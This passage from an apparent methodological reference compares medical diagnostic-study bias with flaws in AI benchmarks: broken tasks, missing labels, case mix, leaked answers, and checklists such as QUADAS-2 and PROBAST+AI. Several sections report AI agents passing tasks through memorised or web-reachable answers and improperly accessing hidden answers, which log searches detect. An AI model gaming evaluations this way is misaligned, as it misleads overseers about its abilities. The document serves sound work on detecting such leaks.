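Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks. If engineers had reviewed a random 50 of them and found 5 broken, the estimated share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark would have risen from 34% to about 40%. Such a sample would also have shown how readily the engineers call an ordinary task broken. They saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" wasn't the most common verdict on any of them.

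Dan and colleagues reviewed every task. In 403 of the 480 tasks they repaired or removed, the main defect, such as an unstated requirement or an unreliable grading program, made correct solutions fail. In another 56, the main defect was a leaked solution or a weak test, both of which favour the model. Their total is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files.

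Their method shows why an audit has to look beyond failures. In one part, an AI judge read failed runs and decided whether the model or the task was to blame, which led to flags on 54 tasks. This approach can only reveal faults that lower a model's score. In the other part, an AI agent compared the instructions, tests and official solution whether or not any model had passed, and a human reviewed its flags. This approach flagged 161 tasks and could also reveal weak tests. For example, one task asked for a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from repeating work. The tests covered only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

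Correcting faulty tasks can change scores a lot while barely changing the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

### Diseases that doctors haven't recorded

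Researchers who use hospital records as labels often count everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy, including people whom doctors never tested. In the example with 1,000 people, this would count the 720 unchecked negative results as correct. Sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 95.2%, even though the test misses a third of the cases.

In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how many cases such labels miss. They used data on 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from all participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. The records showed no earlier diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with haemoglobin low enough for anaemia.

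A single abnormal result doesn't establish a diagnosis, and some of the missing records reflect temporary or borderline abnormalities that a doctor might reasonably leave uncoded. Among people who had low haemoglobin at the start and still had no record when the project measured them again a few years later, only 26% still had low haemoglobin.

The gaps in the records weren't random, either. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had their blood sugar tested in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. This is partly because doctors regularly test patients who already have the diagnosis. But a model can learn the same pattern and predict who has seen a doctor rather than who is ill. A simple correction that assumes every sick person is equally likely to have a record of their illness would not remove this error.

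Jeong and colleagues compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on the blood results. They used each model to select the tenth of the undiagnosed people with the highest predicted risk of being ill. The groups selected using the models trained on recorded diagnoses included 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results.

Waiting for later diagnoses doesn't solve the problem. Of the people first recorded as having diabetes in the year after joining, 48% already had blood sugar in the diabetes range when they joined. A model that seems to predict future diabetes may therefore be detecting existing diabetes. For anaemia, among several models of the same type trained on different labels, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

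In cancer screening, researchers can look for missed cases in a cancer registry, which lists cancers diagnosed in a region or country. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million screening examinations. Only seven linked women with negative results to a registry, while six reported only the cancers that screening had found. (The review also says that eleven studies had complete follow-up, but its discussion repeats that six did not.)

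Screening with AI support found about as many cancers as conventional screening (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). That comparison doesn't require a registry, because a cancer that both methods miss is absent from both counts. Measuring sensitivity does require one, because sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds.

Missing follow-up can also make AI look worse than it is. Many of the studies simulated the use of AI on old mammograms. If the AI flags a cancer on a mammogram that the radiologists had cleared, the woman won't have had a biopsy at the time. Without later records, the study would count the AI's correct detection as a false alarm.

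### The mix of easy and hard cases

A test's overall sensitivity is an average of its sensitivity in different groups of patients, weighted by how many sick people belong to each group. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a dental AI system that found 33.6% of lesions smaller than 1 mm and at least 80% of those between 1 and 5 mm, judged against experts' readings of the same scans. If one lesion in ten is small, and taking 80% for the rest, the overall sensitivity is

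0.1 × 33.6% + 0.9 × 80% = 75%

If half of the lesions are small, the headline figure is 57%. The system is the same in both cases, so the figure means little unless the study reports the sizes of the lesions. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that dental AI studies rarely report them.

Specificity likewise depends on what else is wrong with the patients who don't have the disease. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Among the 842 patients without acute heart failure, the test had a specificity of 76%. Of those patients, 72 had a chronic heart problem but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Without them, the specificity would have been about 82%. These figures imply that the test correctly cleared only a few of the 72, perhaps one in ten. A study that recruited healthy volunteers for comparison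 would have missed this weakness.

Leaving out unclear results has a similar effect. Two studies of a bedside ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg reported a sensitivity of 100%. A third, which enrolled patients consecutively and required the person doing the scan to answer yes or no, reported 70%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two had excluded ambiguous scans.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows how much the mix matters for AI. Besides the full set of 642 tasks, Dan and colleagues report scores on a Hard set of 51 of them. Across 11 systems, scores range from 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set and from 52.9% to 98.0% on the Hard set. The published scores also allow a calculation of how each system did on the other 591 tasks, and how it would score if half of the tasks were hard:

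| System | Full set | Hard set | Other 591 tasks | If half were hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 98.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 93.6% | 90.9% |

On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash is 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. If half of the tasks were hard, it would be 15 points behind GPT-6 Astra and 12 behind Claude Sonnet 5. A company that mainly fixes routine bugs could choose Gemini, while one with difficult projects would learn more from the Hard scores. Those scores are less precise, because there are only 51 hard tasks and each is worth about 2 points.

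### Tests built from a model's failures

Developers often make a test harder by keeping the questions that current models get wrong. This puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each solve 800 of 1,000 questions, and 100 questions stump both. If a developer keeps only the 200 that the first model failed, that model scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they did equally well on the original test.

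Running the first model again removes only the part of its disadvantage that was due to bad luck. If it solves 40 of those 200 questions half the time, it will get about 20 right on the second attempt and score 10%, so it will still look far weaker than the other model. The 138 tasks in OpenAI's first audit are a set of this kind, so o3's score on them would be a poor measure of how it compares with other models.

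Dan and colleagues reduced this problem by admitting a task to the Hard set only if at least two of five model families failed it. This spreads the disadvantage over the five families, but a model from another family would still have an advantage. Experts then removed three of the 54 candidates. Dan and colleagues edited the instructions for 39 of the remaining 51 tasks after selecting them, so some tasks may have qualified partly because their original instructions were unclear.

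### How far design faults shift accuracy in medical studies

Researchers have tried to measure these effects by comparing many studies of the same tests. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 218 evaluations of medical tests, of which only 15 met all eight of their quality criteria. Like Rutjes and colleagues, they compared diagnostic odds ratios, which are higher for more accurate tests. Pavlou and colleagues set the results side by side. A figure of 2 means that the odds ratio was twice as high in studies with the fault (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

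| Design fault | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and a separate healthy group | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Different standards for different results | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Only some results checked | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |

A test with 80% sensitivity and specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio to 48 is equivalent to raising both to about 87%, and multiplying it by 2.2 to raising both to about 86%. Lijmer and colleagues found a factor of only 1.3 when the people interpreting the reference test knew the result of the test under study, so the choice of patients seems to matter more than blinding. The 4.9 in the second column is very uncertain because only five of the studies in that column compared severe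 cases with healthy people.

A study that compares only odds ratios can't detect the error that partial checking causes in sensitivity, however large it is, so the values near 1 don't show that partial checking is harmless. In the example with 1,000 people, the odds ratio is 36 both among the checked people and among everyone, but the sensitivity is 95.2% among the checked people and 66.7% among everyone. Checking one negative result in ten divides both the missed cases and the correct all-clears by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

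Newer work gives less consistent results. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024) covered 308 studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders. Laboratory tests had a sensitivity 7.6 percentage points lower and a specificity 16.3 percentage points higher in studies whose selection of patients was doubtful or poorly described. For scans, the differences were small or uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for the different tests and for other faults, none of the effects on the odds ratio remained statistically significant.

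These figures are averages over very different tests, so they don't justify deducting a standard amount from a score. Boschetti and colleagues also point out that the true accuracy of the tests is unknown and that the differences could have other causes. For an AI benchmark, evaluators can often measure the effect directly by rerunning a model on repaired tasks or reporting its scores by difficulty, which takes little effort.

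### When faulty or easy tasks are also leaked

A leaked or memorised answer usually produces a pass, so reviewers who look only at failures are unlikely to find it. OpenAI first noticed signs of training contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. An audit of GPT-5.2's failures would have skipped all 31. In one task, which concerned Django, a tool for building websites, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that such a parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1.

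A model that remembers the benchmark can therefore gain an advantage from its faulty tasks. Suppose two models each solve 369 of the 418 tasks that OpenAI didn't find faulty, and one also passes 31 of the 82 faulty tasks from memory. That model scores 80.0% and the other 73.8%, although they do equally well on the 418 tasks. Deleting the faulty tasks gives both models 88.3%, but it doesn't remove any help from memory on the remaining tasks.

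Deleting leaked tasks can cause a new error if they are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a test has 500 easy tasks, of which a model solves 90% unaided, and 500 hard tasks, of which it solves 40%. Its true score is 65%. The answers to 200 tasks then leak, and the model passes all 200.

| | All leaked tasks are easy | All leaked tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 65% | 65% |
| Reported score | 67% | 77% |
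| Score after deleting the leaked tasks | 58.8% | 71.3% |

If the leaked tasks are easy, the leak adds only 2 points, because the model would have solved most of them anyway. Deleting them lowers the score by 8 points, so treating the whole drop as the effect of the leak would overestimate it fourfold. If the leaked tasks are hard, the leak adds 12 points, but deleting them lowers the score by less than 6 because the remaining test is easier than the original.

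The evaluator can fix this by scoring the easy and hard tasks that didn't leak separately, then weighting the two scores as in the original test. In both columns this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. This works only if the leaked tasks in each group are about as difficult as the others in that group. The evaluator also needs a measure of difficulty that the leak hasn't affected. Pass rates from models that had access to the answers are unsuitable because they make leaked tasks look easy. The evaluator could instead use human results, as Li and colleagues did when they had a clinician attempt EarlyDx.

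## Which study checklists would catch a leaked answer?

Medical researchers use published checklists to plan, describe and criticise studies of diagnostic tests, and AI researchers have begun to write similar lists for benchmarks. A reviewer who follows one carefully can still miss a leaked answer, because the list may have no item that fits the leak, its wording may assume a human reader, or the reviewer may have no way to find out the true answer.

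### What authors disclose and what reviewers judge

Authors use a reporting checklist to make sure their paper describes everything a reader needs to know. Reviewers use a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, point out that people often confuse the two. A study can be well designed but poorly described, or the reverse.

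If a paper states openly that its model received the discharge diagnosis, it satisfies a reporting checklist, but a reviewer using a risk-of-bias tool should rate the result as unreliable. The reviewer depends on that disclosure because, as Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, readers can judge the risk of bias only if the report contains the information they need.

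Reporting checklists do harm when people use them to score a study's quality. This has happened to CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging. Its developers never meant it to measure quality, and they addressed the misuse explicitly in the 2024 version, which has 44 items. A study could report all 44 and still have leaked the answer. The same reservation applies to TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of large language models. Kachmar and colleagues recommend it, but concede that their own framework has no dedicated solution for test material hidden in a model's training data.

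### QUADAS and its successors

The best-known tool for judging diagnostic studies is QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). The original 2003 version has 14 questions. Item 7 is "Was the reference standard independent of the index test", with a note in brackets that the index test must not form part of the reference. This describes strict incorporation bias, so it doesn't fit a model that reads a leaked answer. Items 10 and 12 fit better. Item 10 covers whether the people reading the index test knew the reference result, and item 12 covers whether they had the same clinical data as they would in practice.

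An application outside medicine shows how the checklist items can miss a leak. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, applied the 14 questions to three studies of American police officers who judge whether a driver is under the influence of drugs. The officer examines the driver and names a type of drug, and researchers compare this with the drug the person had taken or with a laboratory test. Kane answered "no" to items 7 and 10 for all three studies.

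In one of the studies, officers made 682 drug predictions and 434 drivers confessed to taking drugs, so at most 64% of the predictions followed a confession. Including cases in which a search had turned up drugs raises that limit to 80%. An officer could therefore predict the laboratory result without recognising any physical signs, much as a language model can find "SAH" in an emergency record without working out the diagnosis.

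Kane discussed the confessions under item 3, which concerns whether the reference standard identifies the right condition, and marked item 12 as not applicable. Answering "yes" to item 12 would also have been defensible, because police officers question drivers in practice. A confession is a fair input if the study measures how well officers identify drug users by any means, but a leak if it measures what they can tell from a physical examination. Reviewers can't answer item 12 until they decide which of these the study measures.

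QUADAS-2 replaced the original QUADAS in 2011. NICE's *Appendix F* reproduces it for reviewers who prepare clinical guidelines for the English health service. The checklist has 11 questions about bias in four areas: the selection of patients, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. Reviewers answer yes, no or unclear, then rate the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear.

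QUADAS-2 has no separate question about incorporation. It has two questions about blinding, one in each direction, and the relevant one for leaked answers is whether the index test was read "without knowledge of the results of the reference standard". QUADAS-2 also dropped the question about whether readers had the same clinical data as they would in practice. A reviewer can still raise this as a concern about applicability, meaning whether the study fits the reviewer's purpose, but it no longer counts directly towards the risk of bias.

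QUADAS-3 followed in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now start by defining an ideal accuracy trial for their question, and later rate each accuracy estimate they selected from a study. Both steps could help with AI evaluations. To define the ideal trial, a reviewer has to think about what the model should be allowed to read. And if a study reports one score with web access and another without it, each score could get its own rating, whereas QUADAS-2 rates the study as a whole.

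The developers of QUADAS-AI, a version for AI, announced it in 2021 and published their plan in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024). Kachmar and colleagues searched for a finished tool on 30 September 2026 and found none. However, they found a dental review that called its method QUADAS-AI and cited the 2021 announcement, so readers can't tell from the name alone which questions the reviewers used.

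### STARD, PROBAST+AI and the agent checklists

The 2015 version of STARD, the reporting checklist for diagnostic studies, has 30 numbered items. Under item 13a, authors report whether clinical information and reference results were "available to the performers or readers of the index test". Under item 13b, they report whether clinical information and index results were "available to the assessors of the reference standard".

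*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items for AI. The two items about blinding became 17a and 17b but kept their wording, which fits AI poorly because an AI model has no human reader. A study's author could take "performers" to mean the technicians who ran the program and answer truthfully that they never saw the diagnoses, even if the program's input contained them.

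Another weakness is that the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist requires only the location of the information for each item. In one preprint's completed copy, the entries for items 17a and 17b both give only a pointer to the first paragraph on model development. A reader who wants to know whether the diagnosis was in the input has to find that paragraph, which may not contain the answer.

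PROBAST+AI is a risk-of-bias tool for models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, divided it into 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Three of the evaluation questions bear on leaks:

- Question 2.4 is whether the inputs were "available at the time the model was intended to be used".
- Question 3.3 is whether the researchers determined the outcome "without use or knowledge of predictor data", where predictor data means the model's inputs.
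- Question 4.5 applies when researchers split their data into training and test sets, and reads in part "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?"

Despite its name, question 4.5 covers only one kind of leak. The glossary defines data leakage as the use of data from a model's development in its evaluation. A diagnosis in the patient's own record is a different fault, so a reviewer has to look for it under question 2.4.

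Question 3.3 is stricter than anything in QUADAS-2. If a dentist labels an X-ray without seeing the AI's output, the study passes QUADAS-2's blinding question, but the answer to 3.3 is "no" because the dentist has used the model's input. Question 3.3 would also catch the autism datasets, where the model receives the same questionnaire answers that determine the label. It is too strict for an ordinary question benchmark, since nobody can write an answer key without reading the questions.

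AI researchers have written checklists specifically for agent benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the 30-item Agent-Eval Checklist for benchmark developers. Under item I2, developers keep reference answers out of files the agent can reach. Item P3 begins "Restrict outbound internet to the hosts the task actually needs". Under item L3, developers run an agent that submits an empty answer to every task. If it gets credit on any task, that task's grader is faulty.

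Wang, Li and colleagues also describe the earlier Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which requires both valid tasks and valid outcomes. Its developers found overestimates of up to 100% by manual inspection.

### Which items cover which faults

The table lists the checklist items a reviewer could use to catch each fault. "Indirect" means the item applies only if the reviewer reads it broadly, and a dash means no item addresses the fault.

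| Tool | Answer in the input | Key made from the input or by a model | Answer reachable during the test | Selective checking | Unrepresentative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS (2003) | 10, 12 | 3, indirect | 10, indirect | 5, 6 | 1 |
| QUADAS-2 (2011) | Blinding of the index test | Accuracy of the reference standard, indirect | Blinding of the index test, indirect | All patients had the same reference standard | Consecutive or random sample, no case-control design |
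| STARD 2015 (disclosure only) | 13a | 10b, 11, indirect | 13a, indirect | 16, 19 | 9, 21a, 21b |
| STARD-AI (disclosure only) | 17a | 12, 16a, indirect | 17a, indirect | 20, 24 | 10, 26a, 26b, 28 |
| PROBAST+AI (evaluation) | 2.3, 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4, indirect | 3.2, 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Agent-Eval Checklist | I2, files only | J5, AI judges only | I2, P3 | S3, in part | – |

The medical tools are strongest on the faults in the last two columns, which have been a problem in medical research for decades. For example, item 5 of the original QUADAS has reviewers check whether all patients, or a random selection of them, received the reference test. Someone evaluating an AI system could use the same check to find out whether experts reviewed only the system's failures.

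The Agent-Eval Checklist is strongest where the medical tools are vague, because it names the places where an agent can find answers, and an evaluator can check them one at a time. But it has no item on whether the tasks resemble real work, and I2 covers files but not the wording of a task, so a bug report that contains the fix would pass.

Only PROBAST+AI deals directly with an answer key that comes from the model's own input. With the other medical tools, a reviewer has to raise the problem under a general question about whether the reference standard is accurate. The nearest item in the Agent-Eval Checklist for answer keys written by a language model is J5, which covers comparing an AI judge's scores with fixed rules where possible. This comparison helps in evaluating code that can be run, but not essays.

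### Hospital deaths and billing codes

Suppose a hospital published a model like the one Ramadan and colleagues built, which uses billing codes to predict whether a patient will die during the same stay, and recommended it to doctors. PROBAST+AI is the appropriate tool, and its question 2.4 would reveal the problem, because a doctor who wants a prediction on the first day doesn't have the final codes.

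Question 2.3, which covers whether someone recorded the inputs "without knowledge of outcome data", should also catch the leak, because a coder who enters brain death knows what happened to the patient. A reviewer might still answer "yes", because software extracted the codes from a database and nobody appears to have made a judgement.

The reviewer would probably answer "yes" to question 4.5, which is correct by the tool's definition but misleading. None of Ramadan and colleagues' test patients were in the training data, so no development data entered the test. Someone who looks only for the word "leakage" in the checklist would tick that item and check nothing else.

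Item 7 of the original QUADAS would also miss the leak. A reviewer would correctly answer "yes", because the billing codes weren't used to establish that a patient had died. Item 12 would catch the leak, because the model had information that doctors wouldn't have in practice. A reviewer using QUADAS-2 could also catch it through the blinding question, but only by treating a code in the input as knowledge of the outcome.

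STARD wouldn't necessarily catch the leak. Authors could report under item 13a that the model received codes from the same admission, but a reader would have to know when hospitals assign those codes to recognize the problem. Ramadan and colleagues presumably identified the well-cited papers that used such codes from the papers' descriptions of their inputs. Reviewers and editors could have read those descriptions too.

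### SWE-bench Pro with the web open

If an agent on SWE-bench Pro can read the project's later history on the web, item P3 of the Agent-Eval Checklist should catch the leak. An evaluator who left the internet open can't truthfully say that the agent could reach only the sites it needed.

Item I2 should catch an answer leaked through the project history, but an evaluator could easily tick it by mistake. The developers' fix is among thousands of recorded changes, so someone who looks through the folders for answer files won't see it.

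P3 can also fail. Many tasks need software packages, so an evaluator may allow a package service and consider the item satisfied. But a site the task requires can also hold the answer, as CAISI found with o3, so the evaluator has to limit what the agent can fetch from it, not just which sites the agent can visit.

L3 would give a reassuring result whether or not the answers had leaked. The agent it tests submits nothing and looks nothing up, so it would fail every task even if all the fixes were online.

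The medical tools weren't designed for coding benchmarks, but their questions translate fairly easily. A reviewer would correctly answer "yes" to QUADAS item 7, because programmers wrote the fixes and tests before the agent attempted the tasks. The reviewer would probably also answer "yes" to the QUADAS-2 blinding question, because the evaluator withheld the official fix and the hidden tests. That answer would be wrong, because the agent could find the fix. Question 2.4 of PROBAST+AI works better because it covers whether the information was available at the intended time of use, and a programmer repairing the bug at the time couldn't have consulted the later fix.

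These items don't measure how much the open web affected a model's score. A reviewer would have to answer "no" to P3 for both evaluations, but sealing the channels lowered Opus 4.8 Max's score much more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

### How well reviewers use the tools

Kane cites earlier studies in which reviewers who used the original QUADAS agreed at high rates. That is good evidence that the questions are clear, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, because two reviewers who read the same paper depend on the same description. If the paper wrongly states that the agent had no access to the hidden tests, both reviewers will probably tick the blinding question, an example of shared-source error.

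Reviewers in AI research haven't used the tools consistently. In *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022) examined 48 reviews of diagnostic AI published by the end of 2020 (the abstract gives the number as 50). Only 36 assessed the quality of the studies they covered, and 27 used QUADAS-2. Several others modified their tools, and one team kept only the QUADAS questions it considered applicable.

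Across the reviews that used QUADAS-2, the reviewers rated 423 studies. These are the shares they rated as having a high or unclear risk of bias:

| Area of QUADAS-2 | Studies with high or unclear risk |
|---|---|
| Selection of patients | 57.5% |
| Flow and timing | 37.1% |
| Reference standard | 28.6% |
| Index test | 26.0% |

Leaked answers and shared errors should appear in the ratings for the index test and reference standard, but the low figures there don't show that such faults are rare. Among 115 studies of CT, MRI and similar scans, reviewers rated 81% as low risk for the reference standard and none as high. If an expert labelled the same scan the model received but didn't see the model's output, the study would pass the blinding question. The reviewer could then rate the risk as low, unless the general question about the reference's accuracy raised doubts.

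Researchers who write their own questions can also miss a leaked answer. Van der Waerden, Volleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for the analysis of intracoronary optical coherence tomography images*, considered QUADAS-2 poorly suited to AI and instead used nine questions to assess 91 papers on images taken inside the heart's arteries. They asked whether several people had labelled the images but not whether the labels came from anything other than the images, even though only four of the papers used tissue samples as the reference. They did ask a useful question that QUADAS-2 lacks, which was whether images from the same patient or recording appeared in both the training and test data.

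Even when reviewers notice a doubtful reference standard, they may not consider how it affects the results. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe earlier reviews of dental AI that listed variation in reference standards as one reason results differed between studies. In one of those reviews, all 47 studies relied on human interpretation. The reviewers treated this as a source of variation rather than as an error that carries over into the average accuracy.

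Different tools may also lead to different ratings. Kachmar and colleagues cite two reviews of AI for detecting tooth decay. One used QUADAS-2 and rated 11 of 42 studies (26%) at low risk in every area, while the other used a modified version and rated 19 of 23 (83%) at low risk. The reviews covered different sets of studies, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the tool, and nobody has had both teams assess the same papers.

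### Missing information

Reviewers often can't answer the most important question, which is whether all inputs would be available when doctors used the model. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer research, applied the older version of PROBAST to 152 models. On this question, the reviewers apparently answered "yes" for 91 models and "no" for none, and found no information for the other 61 (40%).

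It is possible that none of the 152 models had this fault, but the reviewers also seem to have found too little information on 78 of them (51%) to tell whether the people who measured the inputs knew the outcome. Researchers who don't realise that an input dates from after the event have no reason to mention its date, so a model with a leak may be more likely to be rated "no information" than "no".

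Poor reporting can discourage reviewers from using a better tool. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST instead of the AI version. Many of the studies didn't describe their safeguards against leakage, and the reviewers expected an assessment with the newer tool to be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". They also wanted their results to be comparable with earlier reviews. Both reasons are understandable, but readers would have learned something from seeing many "no information" answers to question 4.5.

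Reporting checklists should reduce this problem if authors complete them. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis of papers that mentioned CLAIM, which found that authors often said they had followed the checklist without supplying a completed copy. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a 2026 review, warns that STARD-AI lacks detailed instructions and that its length could put authors off.

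The evidence on QUADAS-3 is mostly about whether people can use it. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (2025) describes how the tool's developers tried it on five papers, tested it with 16 people at a conference, listened to seven researchers think aloud while using it, and surveyed seven who had applied it in real reviews. Most users liked it, and the developers revised it in response to their comments. To find out whether it helps reviewers catch leaks, someone would have to give them studies with known leaks and count how many they find.

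### Leaks the authors don't know about

One objection to all these lists is that authors can honestly tick a box about a leak they haven't noticed. CAISI could have done so before it discovered the stray Cybench flag, and so could Luo and colleagues before they discovered that their repair had left a hidden test readable.

The objection is right about checklists that accept a simple "yes", and adding items wouldn't help. It is weaker when an item requires evidence. Question 4.5 of PROBAST+AI is better in this respect, because a reviewer who finds no evidence that the researchers avoided leakage can't answer "yes", however sincere the researchers were.

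For an agent, evidence of a leak can come from searching its logs. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the runs in which people found improper access to the answer. A scanner with that detection rate would miss a single such run 30% of the time, but if its misses were independent, it would miss all three of three such runs only about 3% of the time (0.3³). A search is therefore much better at revealing a widespread leak than a rare one, though a rare leak also distorts the score less. This calculation is optimistic, because a scanner that doesn't recognise a particular trick will probably miss it every time.

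Evaluators can also learn from leaks that others have found. NIST (2025) encourages them to examine transcripts for cheating and share the results, so that other teams can add what they find to their own checklists. The Agent-Eval Checklist is based on a review of reported incidents. It will always be somewhat behind the newest models, so a checklist completed when the benchmark came out can't replace new log searches.

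### Questions for reviewing an AI evaluation

The following questions are this reference's own, adapted from items in the checklists above. Each comes with the evidence that would justify a "yes".

| Question | Adapted from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would everything in the input be available when someone uses the model? | QUADAS 12, PROBAST+AI 2.4 | The time when each input became readable, compared with the time of the decision |
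| 2. Did the evaluator keep the answer, and strong cues to it, out of everything the model could read? | QUADAS-2 blinding question, Agent-Eval I2 and P3 | A partial-input baseline; for agents, a log search and a rerun with the channels closed |
| 3. Does the answer key come from a source independent of the model and its input? | QUADAS 7, PROBAST+AI 3.3 | A description of what the labellers saw, and a comparison with an independent reference on a sample |
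| 4. Did passes and failures have the same chance of review? | QUADAS 5 and 6 | Counts of reviewed and unreviewed results, including a random sample of passes |
| 5. Do the test cases match the intended use? | QUADAS 1, STARD-AI 28 | The number of cases and the score at each level of difficulty |
| 6. Did the developers keep the test data out of training? | PROBAST+AI 4.5 | Separate patients in the two sets, or tasks that are private or newer than the model |

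A "no" doesn't always make the score worthless. The developer of dental software can answer "no" to question 3 and report the result as agreement with dentists. An evaluator whose emergency records name the disease can answer "no" to question 2 and report those cases separately.

Evaluators who haven't collected the evidence should answer "unclear", as QUADAS-2 allows. Outsiders will often have to answer "unclear" to question 2, because the logs usually belong to whoever ran the test. Terminal-Bench requires developers to submit complete logs for every passing trial, which would let a reviewer check the answer. These six questions are untested, so it isn't known how often two reviewers would agree on the answers or how many leaks the questions would help them find.
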